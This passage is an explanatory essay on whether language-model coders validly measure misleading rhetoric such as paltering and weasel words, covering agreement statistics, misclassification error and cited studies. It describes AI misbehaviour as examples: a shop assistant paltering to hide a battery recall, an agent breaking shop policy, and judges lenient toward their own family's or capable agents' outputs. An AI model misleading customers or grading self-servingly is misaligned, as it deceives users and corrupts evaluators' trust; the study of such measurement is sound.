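# Validity of language models as automated coders of misleading rhetoric

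## What a language model coder does and what valid labels require

Content analysis is a research method for turning texts into counts. Researchers write a codebook that defines each category and gives rules for doubtful cases, and trained readers called coders mark which categories apply to each text. In recent years, many researchers have instead used large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to do the coding. An LLM coder, also called an LLM judge, annotator or autorater, is a model prompted to label texts using a codebook. Much of the appeal is that LLM coders are cheap. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, found that several models could code 50,000 short posts for a few dollars.

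Researchers now use language model coders to count misleading rhetoric, often in text that AI models have written. Much of this rhetoric contains no false sentences. Paltering is the use of literally true statements to create a false impression, usually by leaving something out. Weasel words are vague qualifiers or unnamed authorities ("experts believe") that let a speaker avoid committing to a claim anyone could check. Each is a tactic, meaning a rhetorical move that a codebook defines and a coder marks as present or absent. A study then reports the percentage of a model's answers that contain paltering, and this figure is only as valid as the labels used to calculate it.

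### From one answer to a percentage

Suppose a shop sells refurbished laptops through a chat assistant. The assistant's instructions include the fact that the manufacturer has recalled the battery in one model because it can overheat. A customer asks whether that laptop's battery is any good, and the assistant replies: "Many of our customers are delighted with it. We fitted a new battery in March, and it may run for up to ten hours." Every sentence in the reply is true, but the new battery is one of the recalled ones.

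To code this answer, a researcher pastes the codebook's definitions into a prompt, adds the customer's question and the reply, and asks for a yes or no on each tactic. The model returns text, perhaps a short justification followed by "weasel words: yes; paltering: no". A script extracts the two verdicts and stores them as 1 and 0. The researcher then runs the same prompt over, say, 10,000 answers. If 2,300 of them get a 1 for weasel words, the apparent prevalence, the share of texts that the coder marks, is 23%. The true prevalence, the share of texts that contain the tactic, is unknown until somebody checks the model's labels.

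Haman defines a coder as a specific model version together with a prompt and a sampling configuration (the settings that control how random each reply is), so changing any of these produces a different coder. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares the LLM coder to a trained coder who follows a codebook, and calls for the same reliability checks. That comparison describes the aim fairly, but the model may not follow the codebook. Li (2026) points out in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* that a correct label may come from the supplied definition, from the model's existing associations with the category's name, or from patterns in the worked examples. The phrase "weasel words" presumably occurs many times in any large model's training data, so a codebook that defines it more narrowly than everyday usage may have little effect. This will not be apparent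 from the labels alone if the two meanings mostly coincide.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran the full procedure on 1,207 conversations between shoppers and chatbots instructed to promote certain e-books. Three LLM coders from different developers checked every book description for eleven tactics, and a tactic counted as present only when all three marked it. For each conversation, the researchers computed the share of descriptions that contained each tactic. The unit of coding and the unanimity rule both affect these percentages, regardless of how accurate the individual coders are. Coding descriptions instead of whole conversations makes the number of descriptions the denominator, and requiring unanimity reduces false marks but makes missed cases more likely.

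### What the words show and what only the facts show

A coder can point to the weasel words in the laptop answer: "many of our customers", "may" and "up to". The coder still needs some judgement, because "may" can also express honest uncertainty. The word is therefore a surface marker, meaning a feature that often accompanies a tactic but is not itself the tactic. The exchange contains everything needed to make that judgement.

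Paltering is different because the correct label depends on a fact that the reply doesn't mention. If the manufacturer had never recalled the battery, the assistant could give the same answer word for word, and it would be ordinary sales talk. A human or machine coder who sees only the question and the reply therefore has to guess, probably from surface markers such as an enthusiastic tone.

The remedy is to put the missing fact into the prompt. Salvi and colleagues gave each LLM coder the catalogue entry for every book, including its description, rating and number of reviews. The coders needed these entries to identify "hard fabrication", which covers claims that the catalogue shows to be false, such as an inflated rating. "Negative contrast", an explicit unfavourable comparison with another recommended book, can be coded from the conversation alone.

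Even a coder that has the relevant facts may miss an error. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested LLM coders on medical notes that AI systems draft from recorded consultations in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They built 500 pairs of notes, one clean and one with a single planted error, and gave the coder the transcript along with each note. A coder succeeded on a pair if it scored the flawed note below the clean one, so guessing would give a success rate of 0.5. Across eight designs, the success rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Rewording the prompt, taking votes and automated prompt optimisation did not produce usable detection of omissions. Detection improved when the coder had to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. The better of two such methods caught 36.9%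 of the notes with omissions, with a false alarm rate of 6.2%.

These figures probably understate how well a coder could judge the laptop answer. With a consultation, the coder has to work out which of dozens of facts is missing, whereas a researcher who planted the recall can ask about it by name. But if the researcher only supplies a page of background and asks "is this answer paltering?", the coder again has to find the missing fact, as in the test by Fox and colleagues.

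### Intent and its stand-ins

Definitions of misleading tactics tend to mention purpose. The codebook in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), for example, requires that a paltering statement "intentionally omit key context", although it identifies weasel words largely by listing typical ones. But nobody can determine intention from a transcript. The assistant might have left out the recall to close the sale, because the customer's question did not prompt it to mention the recall, or because short answers scored well in training. Researchers also disagree about whether language models have intentions at all.

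A codebook can replace the intention to mislead with something a coder can check. For a planted fact such as the recall, the simplest substitute is whether the reply explicitly mentions it. Liang and colleagues asked their coder a question of this form in a separate part of the same study. A fuller codebook would split paltering into four conditions: (1) the statements in the reply are true, (2) the assistant's instructions contained a fact that bears on the customer's question, (3) the reply does not disclose that fact, and (4) a customer who relied on the reply would probably believe something false. The coder answers each condition separately, and a written rule (here, that all four must hold) turns the answers into a label.

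In *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?*, Pita (2026) proposes this kind of decomposition for theoretical concepts in general, with a verbatim passage to support every answer. A wrong label can then be traced to the condition that failed. Pita leaves the full demonstration to later work. Paltering is difficult for the method because no quoted passage can prove that something is missing. The coder would instead have to quote the recall from the instructions and report that nothing in the reply matches it.

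When coders use disclosure as a stand-in for deception, they give a careless omission and a calculated one the same label. They also pass a reply that mentions "a routine manufacturer's notice affecting some units", which partly discloses the recall but may mislead just as much as an omission. A study that codes disclosure therefore measures how often material facts go unmentioned, which is worth knowing but is a more modest finding than how often a model tries to deceive.

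### Why agreement does not establish validity

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, say that any coding procedure should be reliable, meaning that different coders can reproduce the labels, and valid, meaning that the labels track the concept as the researcher has defined it. These requirements can conflict. A rule that marks every text containing "may" as evasive is perfectly reproducible but measures evasiveness poorly. A rule that asks for an overall judgement of evasiveness comes closer to the concept but leaves more room for coders to differ.

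Coders can agree with each other and all be wrong. If two LLM coders and a human read the laptop answer without the recall notice, all three may well wrongly label it "no paltering". The same happens when coders share a mistaken rule of thumb. Pita describes an experiment by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT and human raters scored transcripts of speed dates for romantic attraction. The researchers knew which couples had exchanged contact details. Scores from the model and the humans correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but with this outcome at only about 0.12. Both had treated negations as a sign of rejection, although negations weakly predicted attraction in these conversations. This is a single study, and it tested predicting an outcome rather than applying a codebook, but coders could easily make the same kind of mistake with tactics that have familiar surface markers.

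A coder's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence of validity. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, had a model score 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation on AI regulation for how much concern they expressed about safety, rights and explainability. Scores from five runs correlated above 0.99 with each other. The same organisations had also rated their concern in a survey, and the model's scores correlated with those ratings at only 0.03 to 0.18. The model may still have read the texts correctly, since an organisation may express one level of concern in public and report another in a questionnaire. But the agreement between runs does not show whether the scores reflected the organisations' public statements or their survey answers.

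Overall agreement with humans can also hide a failure in one category. *From Repetition to Recognition* (2026) used a panel of eight LLM coders, made from two models with four personas each, to sort clusters of texts that might carry disinformation narratives. The panel agreed with the human majority on whether a cluster held a narrative about as well as humans agreed with one another. But on one dataset, humans flagged 76 clusters as narratives missing from the existing list, and the panel unanimously flagged only 12 of them. Some loss is expected when all eight coders must agree, but no voting threshold recovered more than 26% of the clusters that humans had placed outside the subject.

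Researchers check an LLM coder against reference labels, which usually come from a person. This check is only as reliable as the reference labels. When the model's label differs from a human reference label, Nakamura and colleagues note, the model may be wrong, the human may be wrong, or the text and the codebook may allow both readings. Researchers cannot tell which is the case from the comparison alone.

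### The two-by-two table

With that reservation, nearly every measure of a coder's performance comes from four counts.

| | Reference label: present | Reference label: absent |
|---|---|---|
| Coder marks the tactic | a (correct marks) | b (false marks) |
| Coder leaves it unmarked | c (missed cases) | d (correctly left unmarked) |

- Sensitivity is a / (a + c), the share of texts containing the tactic that the coder marks.
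- Specificity is d / (b + d), the share of texts without the tactic that the coder leaves unmarked.
- Precision is a / (a + b), the share of the coder's marks that are correct.
- Raw agreement is (a + d) / N, where N is the number of texts.

Raw agreement flatters a coder when one label dominates. If 10% of texts contain a tactic, a coder that never marks anything agrees with the reference label 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, give the formula as

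κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the raw agreement and Pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each side uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The coder that never marks anything scores 0.

A hypothetical coder with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity codes 1,000 texts for a common tactic and 1,000 for a rare one.

| | Common tactic | Rare tactic |
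|---|---|---|
| Texts containing the tactic | 500 | 100 |
| Correct marks (a) | 450 | 90 |
| False marks (b) | 50 | 90 |
| Missed cases (c) | 50 | 10 |
| Correctly left unmarked (d) | 450 | 810 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 90% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.59 |

For the common tactic, the coder's labels and the reference labels are each "present" for half the texts. By chance, both would be "present" for 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of texts and both "absent" for another 0.25, so Pₑ is 0.50 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. For the rare tactic, the coder's labels are "present" for 18% of texts and the reference labels for 10%. Chance agreement is 0.18 × 0.10 + 0.82 × 0.90 = 0.756, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.756) / (1 − 0.756) = 0.59. The coder is equally accurate in both columns, but kappa is lower for the rare tactic because chance alone produces more agreement there.

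Published results show the same drop. Shankar and Bangdiwala construct two tables, each with 85% agreement, and obtain a kappa of 0.70 for the balanced table and 0.32 for the skewed one. In *Same question, different history* (2026), two LLM coders labeled some 62,000 texts for a category that occurred in roughly 5% of them. The coders agreed on 97% of the texts, but kappa was 0.60.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned to the texts at random. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, count it among the most flexible measures for studies with several coders, and it tolerates missing labels. Rarity still affects it, and for the rare tactic above, alpha is 0.58. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points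 out that alpha also does not separate systematic bias from random error. This matters a good deal for a prevalence figure, because false marks and missed cases cancel out only when they are equally numerous.

Some researchers regard the low scores as an artefact. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) reports 94.9% average agreement between two coders over ten categories, several of them rare, with kappa and alpha both around 0.51. It prefers AC1, a statistic that assumes less chance agreement when one label dominates, which came out at 0.93. AC1 seems a poor choice for counting rare tactics, because for the rare tactic in the table it gives the working coder 0.87 and a coder that never marks anything 0.89. The drop in kappa reflects a real problem, since half of the working coder's marks are false. No single score replaces the four counts, and for very rare tactics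 the sample may contain no cases to count. Salvi and colleagues could not compute sensitivity for one tactic because their validation sample, 75 book descriptions with human labels, contained no claim about a book that was both negative and false.

### What each kind of study can answer

In an agreement study, humans and an LLM coder label the same texts with the same codebook, and their labels fill in the two-by-two table. The table gives an estimate of how often, and in which direction, the coder departs from human judgement on similar texts. It provides little evidence about why the labels match.

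To learn why a model assigned a label, researchers need a perturbation experiment, in which they change one feature and check whether the label changes. They could remove "many of our customers" and "may" from the laptop answer but leave the omission; a coder that tracks paltering should still mark the answer as paltering. Or they could keep the answer and delete the recall from the background facts, and the coder should then no longer mark it. Li applies the same idea to the codebook, giving the model definitions that conflict with the labels' original meanings to see which it follows.

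When a study compares AI models, a coder may be lenient toward text from its own developer's models. Researchers cannot detect this with a single coder, because a low count for one model might mean that the coder is lenient or that the model misleads less. In a crossed comparison, several coders label the output of several models. Researchers can then check whether each coder's counts are lower for its own developer's models, after adjusting for how strict the coder is in general and how the other coders rate the same texts. *Same question, different history* instead let no coder label its own model's output, which prevents leniency toward that output but does not measure it.

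A statistical correction leaves the coder's errors in place and estimates what the percentage would have been without them. The researcher draws a sample of texts, has people label it, and uses the differences between their labels and the coder's to adjust the figure for the whole collection. Haman describes one such method, design-based supervised learning, which yields valid margins of error and estimates whose bias vanishes as the samples grow. The correction treats the human labels as correct, so if the people who labelled the laptop answers also lacked information about the recall, it will move the paltering figure towards their mistake.

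## How labelling errors distort prevalence figures and comparisons

Anyone who knows a coder's sensitivity and specificity can calculate how far its percentages will be from the truth. Suppose an LLM coder has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.92 for weasel words, and it reads 1,000 answers, of which 50 contain the tactic. On average, it correctly marks 85% of those 50 (42.5 answers) and wrongly marks 8% of the other 950 (76 answers). The study therefore reports 118.5 marked answers, an apparent prevalence of 11.85%, when the true prevalence is 5%.

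The same steps work for any coder and give the misclassification equation:

apparent prevalence = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence)

The first product is the share of texts correctly marked, and the second is the share falsely marked. Epidemiologists have long used this equation for screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers.

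If 400 of the 1,000 answers contain weasel words, the coder marks 340 of them and 48 of the other 600, giving an apparent prevalence of 38.8%. This is close to the true 40% because the 60 missed cases and 48 false marks nearly cancel out. The coder is no better at reading these answers, and it makes more mistakes than before (108 instead of 83.5).

For this coder, the equation simplifies to 8% + 0.77 × true prevalence. A model that never used weasel words would score 8%, and one that always used them would score 85%. The multiplier, 0.77, is Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is 1 for a perfect coder and 0 for one that marks texts at random.

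| True prevalence | Apparent prevalence | Share of marks that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.00% | 0% |
| 1% | 8.77% | 10% |
| 5% | 11.85% | 36% |
| 15% | 19.55% | 65% |
| 40% | 38.80% | 88% |
| 80% | 69.60% | 98% |

The apparent prevalence matches the true prevalence when the latter is (1 − specificity) / [(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − specificity)], or 34.8% for this coder. The coder overstates the tactic's prevalence below that point and understates it above. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, which has a crossover at 75%.

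A coder that misses most cases has a much lower crossover, the true prevalence above which it undercounts. If a coder detected paltering as well as the better fact-listing method in the test by Fox and colleagues detected omissions (36.9% caught, 6.2% false alarms), the crossover would be about 9%. A true prevalence of 5% would appear as 7.7%, but a true prevalence of 30% would appear as only 15.4%. LLM coders can therefore understate prevalence as well as overstate it.

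### Why false marks dominate when a tactic is rare

When a tactic is rare, a coder has few cases to miss but can wrongly mark nearly any text in the collection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for the image-sharing platform Pinterest, where a language model labels a daily sample of posts to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks a given rule.

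If a violation accounts for 0.1% of views, a million views include 1,000 of violating content, and a labeller with 90% sensitivity marks 900 of them. If the labeller's specificity is 99.9%, it also wrongly marks 0.1% of the remaining views, which adds 999 false marks. The measured prevalence is then 0.19%, an overstatement of 90%. Lowering the sensitivity to 50% would remove 400 correct marks and reduce the overstatement to 50%, so the prevalence figure would be more accurate even though the labeller missed more violations.

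Dividing the error by the true prevalence shows why the two kinds of mistake behave so differently:

relative error = (1 − specificity) / true prevalence − [(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − specificity)]

As the true prevalence falls towards zero, the first term grows without limit, while the bracket stays the same. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune their prompts to minimise false marks while keeping sensitivity above a set minimum. They also treat sudden rises in the measured figure as suspect until they have relabelled the sample and had experts check the most influential marks. The experts usually find that false marks fall on borderline rather than plainly harmless material. The same may well be true of weasel words, in which case an inflated figure would still be informative about a model's style, though it would not be the share of answers that meet the codebook's definition.

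It takes many texts to show that false marks are rare enough. If a researcher checks 300 texts without the tactic and finds no false marks, the false-positive rate (1 − specificity) could still be as high as about 1% at the 95% confidence level. For a tactic with a true prevalence of 1%, that rate could nearly double the reported figure.

Validation samples can also hide the problem if manipulation is more common in them than in the material to be coded. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested detectors for ten kinds of manipulation, including weasel words and similar vagueness, on a dataset in which half the responses contained the manipulation. At that prevalence, 91% of the marks from the coder in the weasel-word example would be correct, compared with 36% at a true prevalence of 5%. Srivastav and colleagues conclude that this trade-off between precision and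 prevalence dominates auditing unless false-positive rates are extremely low.

Reports sometimes make a classifier's error rate look low by using the wrong denominator. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), human annotators checked 361 posts that an LLM classifier had not flagged as disclosures and found disclosures in six. The study calls this a false negative rate of 1.7%, but that figure is the share of unflagged posts that contain a disclosure. The false negative rate (1 − sensitivity) is the share of disclosures that the classifier missed. These shares can differ greatly. At a true prevalence of 5%, the coder in the weasel-word example misses 15% of cases, but the missed cases make up less than 1% of the texts it leaves unmarked.

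### Comparing two models

Researchers often care less about the exact percentage than about which model misleads more, but labelling errors can distort comparisons too, even when the coder is equally accurate on both models. Suppose one model uses weasel words in 5% of its answers and another in 15%, and the coder is equally accurate on both. Their apparent rates are 11.85% and 19.55%. The second model uses the tactic three times as often as the first, but its apparent rate is only 1.65 times as high.

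The 8% floor causes most of this. Subtracting one figure from the other cancels it out, but dividing one by the other does not. The difference between the models shrinks less, from 10 points to 7.7, because the coder's errors scale it by the coder's Youden index of 0.77. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, derives the same rescaling for companies that use LLM judges to compare two versions of a product. As long as the coder does better than chance and has the same error rates for both groups, the expected measured difference has the correct sign and is no larger than the true difference.

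To see what happens without equal error rates, it helps to define each group's signed error, which is the share of texts with false marks minus the share with missed cases:

signed error = (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence) − (1 − sensitivity) × true prevalence

A group's apparent prevalence is its true prevalence plus its signed error. Subtracting one group's figure from the other's gives:

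apparent difference − true difference = signed error of group A − signed error of group B

In the weasel-word example, the coder overstates the rate by 4.55 points for the model with a true rate of 15% and by 6.85 points for the model with a true rate of 5%. The measured gap between the models is therefore 2.3 points smaller than the true 10-point gap. The coder's error rates were the same for both models, so the overstatements differ only because the true rates differ.

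Labelling error can distort a comparison much more when its rate differs between the groups, which is called differential error. Suppose the coder tends to mislabel honest uncertainty as weasel words, and one model uses "may" far more often than the other. The coder's specificity might be 0.92 for the cautious model and 0.98 for the blunt one, with a sensitivity of 0.85 for both. If the true rates of weasel words are 5% for the cautious model and 10% for the blunt one, the apparent rates are 11.85% and 10.3%. The cautious model would therefore wrongly appear to use weasel words more often.

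When a coder is more accurate on one model's answers than on another's, the effect on the comparison depends on how common the tactic is. If 5% of each model's answers contain it, a five-point gap in specificity shifts the comparison by 4.75 points, while a five-point gap in sensitivity shifts it by only 0.25. Sensitivity matters more for common outcomes. Schultzberg works through a case in which the new version of a product gives good answers 65% of the time, two points more often than the old one. The judge has a specificity of 0.95 for both versions, but its sensitivity is 0.90 for the old one and 0.87 for the new one. The measured rate of good answers is then expected to fall by 0.25 points, and collecting more answers would narrow the margin of error without removing the bias.

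### Crayton's test of a scorer with a high overall score

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, looked for this problem in a study of how models respond to pressure. Six models answered 180 questions about invented cities, films and scientists under six prompt conditions. One follow-up neutrally asked the model to reconsider, while others pressed it for an answer. An automatic pipeline flagged each response that made an unsupported claim about the invented subject. It used fixed rules for most clear cases and sent ambiguous responses to a language model.

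Crayton checked the pipeline on 288 responses, 48 from each condition, against reference labels from another language model, Mistral Large 3. Overall, the pipeline agreed with these labels on 92.4% of responses. Its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity into a single number, was 0.916 out of a possible 1. The results varied widely by condition.

| Condition | False marks, out of responses without a claim | False-positive rate | Missed cases, out of responses with a claim | Signed error (points) |
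|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | 7 of 21 | 33.3% | 0 of 27 | +14.6 |
| Soft cue | 1 of 38 | 2.6% | 3 of 10 | −4.2 |
| Neutral | 1 of 25 | 4.0% | 0 of 23 | +2.1 |
| Existence | 3 of 32 | 9.4% | 1 of 16 | +4.2 |
| Confidence | 5 of 28 | 17.9% | 0 of 20 | +10.4 |
| Authority | 1 of 20 | 5.0% | 0 of 28 | +2.1 |

The six false-positive rates ranged from 2.6% (one of 38 responses) to 33.3% (seven of 21), but these counts are small. A test did not reject the hypothesis that all six rates were equal (p = 0.105), so this check alone does not establish that the error rates differ.

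A second check gives better evidence because it compares the same cases under different prompts. Crayton had two language models, Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M3, label the responses to four follow-up prompts across 300 combinations of a model and a question. One prompt, "certainty-only", told the model that the user was confident in its knowledge. By the pipeline's labels, the rate of unsupported claims was 9.3 points higher under this prompt than under the neutral one. By Mistral's labels, the difference was 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −3.2 to +7.8), so there may have been no effect. The pipeline overstated the difference by 7.0 points (interval 1.3 to 12.8).

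Unequal true rates cannot explain an overstatement like this, because a coder with the same error rates for both prompts never makes the expected difference larger. Unless the overstatement was due to sampling error, the pipeline must have had different error rates for the two prompts, at least when judged by Mistral's labels. Other differences changed less between the two sets of labels. The "confidence" prompt, which also asserted that the thing existed and asked for an answer without hedging, raised the rate by 11.3 points in the pipeline's labels and 7.0 in Mistral's. A third difference barely changed, from −16.3 to −16.7 points.

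The main weakness is that both reference raters were language models. They disagreed on only 4.75% of the 1,200 responses, and MiniMax's labels also gave a certainty-only difference of 2.3 points, but the two models may share mistakes that a human would notice. Changing just seven of the 600 labels behind the 2.3-point figure could reduce it to zero. The study therefore shows that a pipeline with a high F1 score can give a substantially different estimate of a prompt's effect than another plausible set of labels does, though it doesn't show that the new labels are right.

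Crayton also found that the same pipeline's F1 score dropped from 0.916 to 0.669 on a validation sample of 550 responses that deliberately included many difficult ones. A difficult sample is useful for finding failures, but its error rates do not apply to the whole collection.

### Evidence from tasks with checkable answers

Researchers can avoid doubtful reference labels by studying tasks with checkable outcomes. These tasks concern correctness rather than rhetoric, but they show whether differential error occurs in practice and how large it can get.

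Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two LLM judges grade Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a standard test with an answer key. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate according to the key, but the judges' grades put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. The judges were much worse at telling Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones, with Youden indices of 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen. They did better in mathematics, but both sets of grades still showed a gap of about four points between models that were practically tied.

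*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) reports a similar reversal and traces part of it to one agent's habit of breaking a rule. Two AI agents handled simulated customer-service requests for a shop, and the reference label was whether the shop's database ended up in the correct state. By this standard, the agent based on GPT-4o did 9.0 points worse than the one based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but one judge, GPT-6 Sol, rated it 17.8 points better. The shop's policy barred agents from using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn, and Claude broke this rule in every conversation. The database check did not cover the rule, but the judge was prompted to assess whether the agent had followed the policy. When the judge rejected conversations that had passed the database check, it cited the rule in about a third of Claude's cases and in none of GPT-4o's.

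It is debatable whether the judge was wrong here, since Claude did break the rule. The judge and the reference labels measured different things, and the models differed on the point where the two definitions diverged. The same problem could easily occur with a codebook for misleading rhetoric. If the human labels count an omission only when it would change the customer's decision, but the LLM coder counts any omission, a model that writes short answers will look worse than it should.

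Jiapeng Li also studied 35 coding agents whose work could be tested by running it. All three judges were more likely to accept failed work from more capable agents, even when comparing failures on the same tasks. If something similar holds for rhetoric, a coder may miss more paltering from the models that are best at it, making them look less misleading than they are in a comparison. The practical harm in the coding study was modest, however. Across 60 comparisons between successive versions, the judges never confidently preferred a version that the tests showed to be significantly worse. In eight cases they reported an improvement when the test results were inconclusive.

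Differential error also arises when a judge's knowledge overlaps with that of the model it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own provider, so a judge's preference for its own model family may add to differential error.

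Differential error is not inevitable. *AI Watchdog* (2026), an experiment on warning people about manipulative chatbots, compared its classifier's mistakes across five conditions and found no significant differences in false positives (p = 0.317) or false negatives (p = 0.695). This check is worth copying, although a non-significant result does not prove the rates were equal. The study also judged the classifier against a script that told the chatbot when to be manipulative, and human coders confirmed the intended manipulation in only 88% of the scripted turns.

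### What the equation leaves open

Given the error rates and the true prevalence, the equation gives the exact direction and size of the expected bias. Someone who knows the error rates can also correct a reported figure by solving the equation for the true prevalence. But the error rates cannot be inferred from the coder's marks alone. An apparent prevalence of 11.85% could come from a true 5% with the coder described above, a true 13.9% with a coder that had the same sensitivity but made no false marks, or a true 0% with a coder whose specificity was 0.88.

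A coder cannot make more false marks than total marks, so a low marking rate limits its false-positive rate. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which used Claude Opus 4.5 to look for rare signs of disempowerment in people's conversations with AI, relies on this to defend a limited check of its rarest categories. It argues that a classifier prone to false positives would have marked many spurious cases in the larger dataset. This is a sound argument for a low false-positive rate, but it gives less support to the prevalence figure. If a coder marks one conversation in 1,000, its false-positive rate can hardly exceed 0.1%, but all of those marks could still be false.

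Error rates therefore have to come from reference labels on the kind of texts that the study counts. Dobi and colleagues weight each post by its views, so a mistake on a popular post distorts their figure more than one on an obscure post. They draw their validation samples from the same weighted pool. For comparisons, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that researchers cannot in general apply a judge's error rates for one agent to another, because the rates can depend on the outputs being judged.

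Without labels for each model, a researcher can still calculate how much differential error would explain a result. Suppose a study reports rates of 11.85% for one model and 19.45% for another. If both had a true rate of 5% and the coder's sensitivity were 0.85 for each, a specificity of 0.92 for the first and 0.84 for the second would produce the whole difference. Crayton's table includes gaps in false-positive rates of 8 percentage points or more, as in this example, though from small samples.

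## Agreement with human coders on persuasion and propaganda written by people

Nakamura and colleagues compared LLM coders with human coders across 14 published political science studies. From each study, they took one concept and 100 random texts, such as party manifestos, parliamentary speeches or World Bank loan conditions. Thirteen language models and the three authors, all doctoral students in political science, then labelled whether the concept was present in each text. The authors used the same short codebooks as the models and did not discuss difficult cases. They also recruited 165 crowd workers online, who each labelled 20 texts from one of the studies.

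The students' agreement with each other varied enormously, even among the concepts that concern rhetoric.

| Concept | Texts | What counts as a "yes" | Krippendorff's alpha | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | Short messages from a laboratory election | An attack on the opponent's conduct, competence or record | 0.869 | 98.7% |
| Moral rhetoric | Statements from party manifestos | Moral values that justify a political claim | 0.460 | 84.7% |
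| Emotive rhetoric | Parliamentary speeches | Emotionally charged words that evoke a reaction | −0.022 | 53.3% |

An alpha of −0.022 for emotive rhetoric means that agreement was slightly worse than chance. The likely reason is that most parliamentary speeches contain some charged language and the codebook does not specify how much counts as emotive rhetoric, whereas an attack on an opponent is either present or absent. A prevalence figure for emotive rhetoric under that codebook would mean very little, whether people or models did the coding.

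The models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other. In the seven studies with the highest human agreement, the students' average alpha with each other was 0.61. Every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, had an alpha of 0.47 to 0.64 with the students. In the other seven studies, the students' average alpha was 0.28, and the same models had alphas of 0.29 to 0.44 with them. Crowd workers agreed with the students less than the models did.

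Models and students also had trouble with the same texts. Nakamura and colleagues set aside one student at a time and checked whether the other two agreed. In the studies with higher agreement, the models matched the student set aside on about 89% of texts when the other two agreed, but on 66% when the other two disagreed. The models also disagreed more with each other on the texts that the students disagreed on.

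### Ambiguous texts and shared mistakes

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from ambiguity in the texts or the codebooks. They report that a clearer codebook raised agreement in the one study where they tried it, and that for most models, small prompt changes altered the labels more often on texts the students had disagreed about.

The evidence rules out carelessness as the main cause. If the students had made mistakes at random, a model would have matched the remaining student equally often whether or not the other two agreed. But a difficult text isn't necessarily ambiguous. The laptop assistant's reply has a correct label, yet people and models who read it without the recall notice might disagree about it in the same way.

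Five political scientists labelled texts from two of the studies, one on climate security and one on fiscal policy. They agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts that were easy for the models and 60% of the time on texts on which the models disagreed. So more subject knowledge would not have settled most of the difficult cases, at least under the same brief codebooks.

On the easy texts in the same comparison, the students and the models gave the same label 96% of the time, but each group agreed with the specialists only about 90% of the time. The students and models may therefore have sometimes made the same mistakes, though the gap is small and is based on ten easy texts from each study.

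Another weakness is that the students had no training, no pilot round and no meetings to reconcile their labels, all of which are normal in content analysis. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) show how much this can matter, using the example of a codebook that sorts statements about European Union summits by whether a politician claims credit, shares it, shifts blame or merely describes the outcome. Coders who had several rounds of training reached an alpha of 0.78, while independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. A model that matches untrained coders may therefore fall well short of a trained team.

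Nakamura and colleagues checked this by repeating the exercise with other studies' original codebooks. For nostalgia in party manifestos, the original four coders had an average alpha of 0.56 with each other, the students had 0.55, and GPT-5.5 agreed with the original coders at 0.54. A task that sorted sentences into economic policy, social policy or neither gave a similar result. There is therefore good evidence that recent models do as well as careful readers with the same instructions. Whether they do as well as a trained team seems to depend on how much of the team's training the codebook includes.

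### What over-marking does to prevalence

Studies of named propaganda techniques are closer to coding misleading rhetoric, and their results are worse. In *Council of LLMs*, Sharma, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 200 sentences from news articles and 200 posts by journalists on X. Humans had labeled half of each set as propaganda. The prompt defined 17 techniques, and a sentence counted as propaganda if the model named any of them.

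The table gives each model's sensitivity (called recall in these studies), its specificity, and the apparent prevalence that the misclassification equation predicts for a collection in which 10% of sentences are propaganda.

| Model | News: sensitivity | News: specificity | News: apparent prevalence | Posts: sensitivity | Posts: specificity | Posts: apparent prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
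| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 47% | 0.79 | 0.74 | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.55 | 50% | 0.73 | 0.80 | 25% |
| o3 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 59% | 0.86 | 0.56 | 48% |
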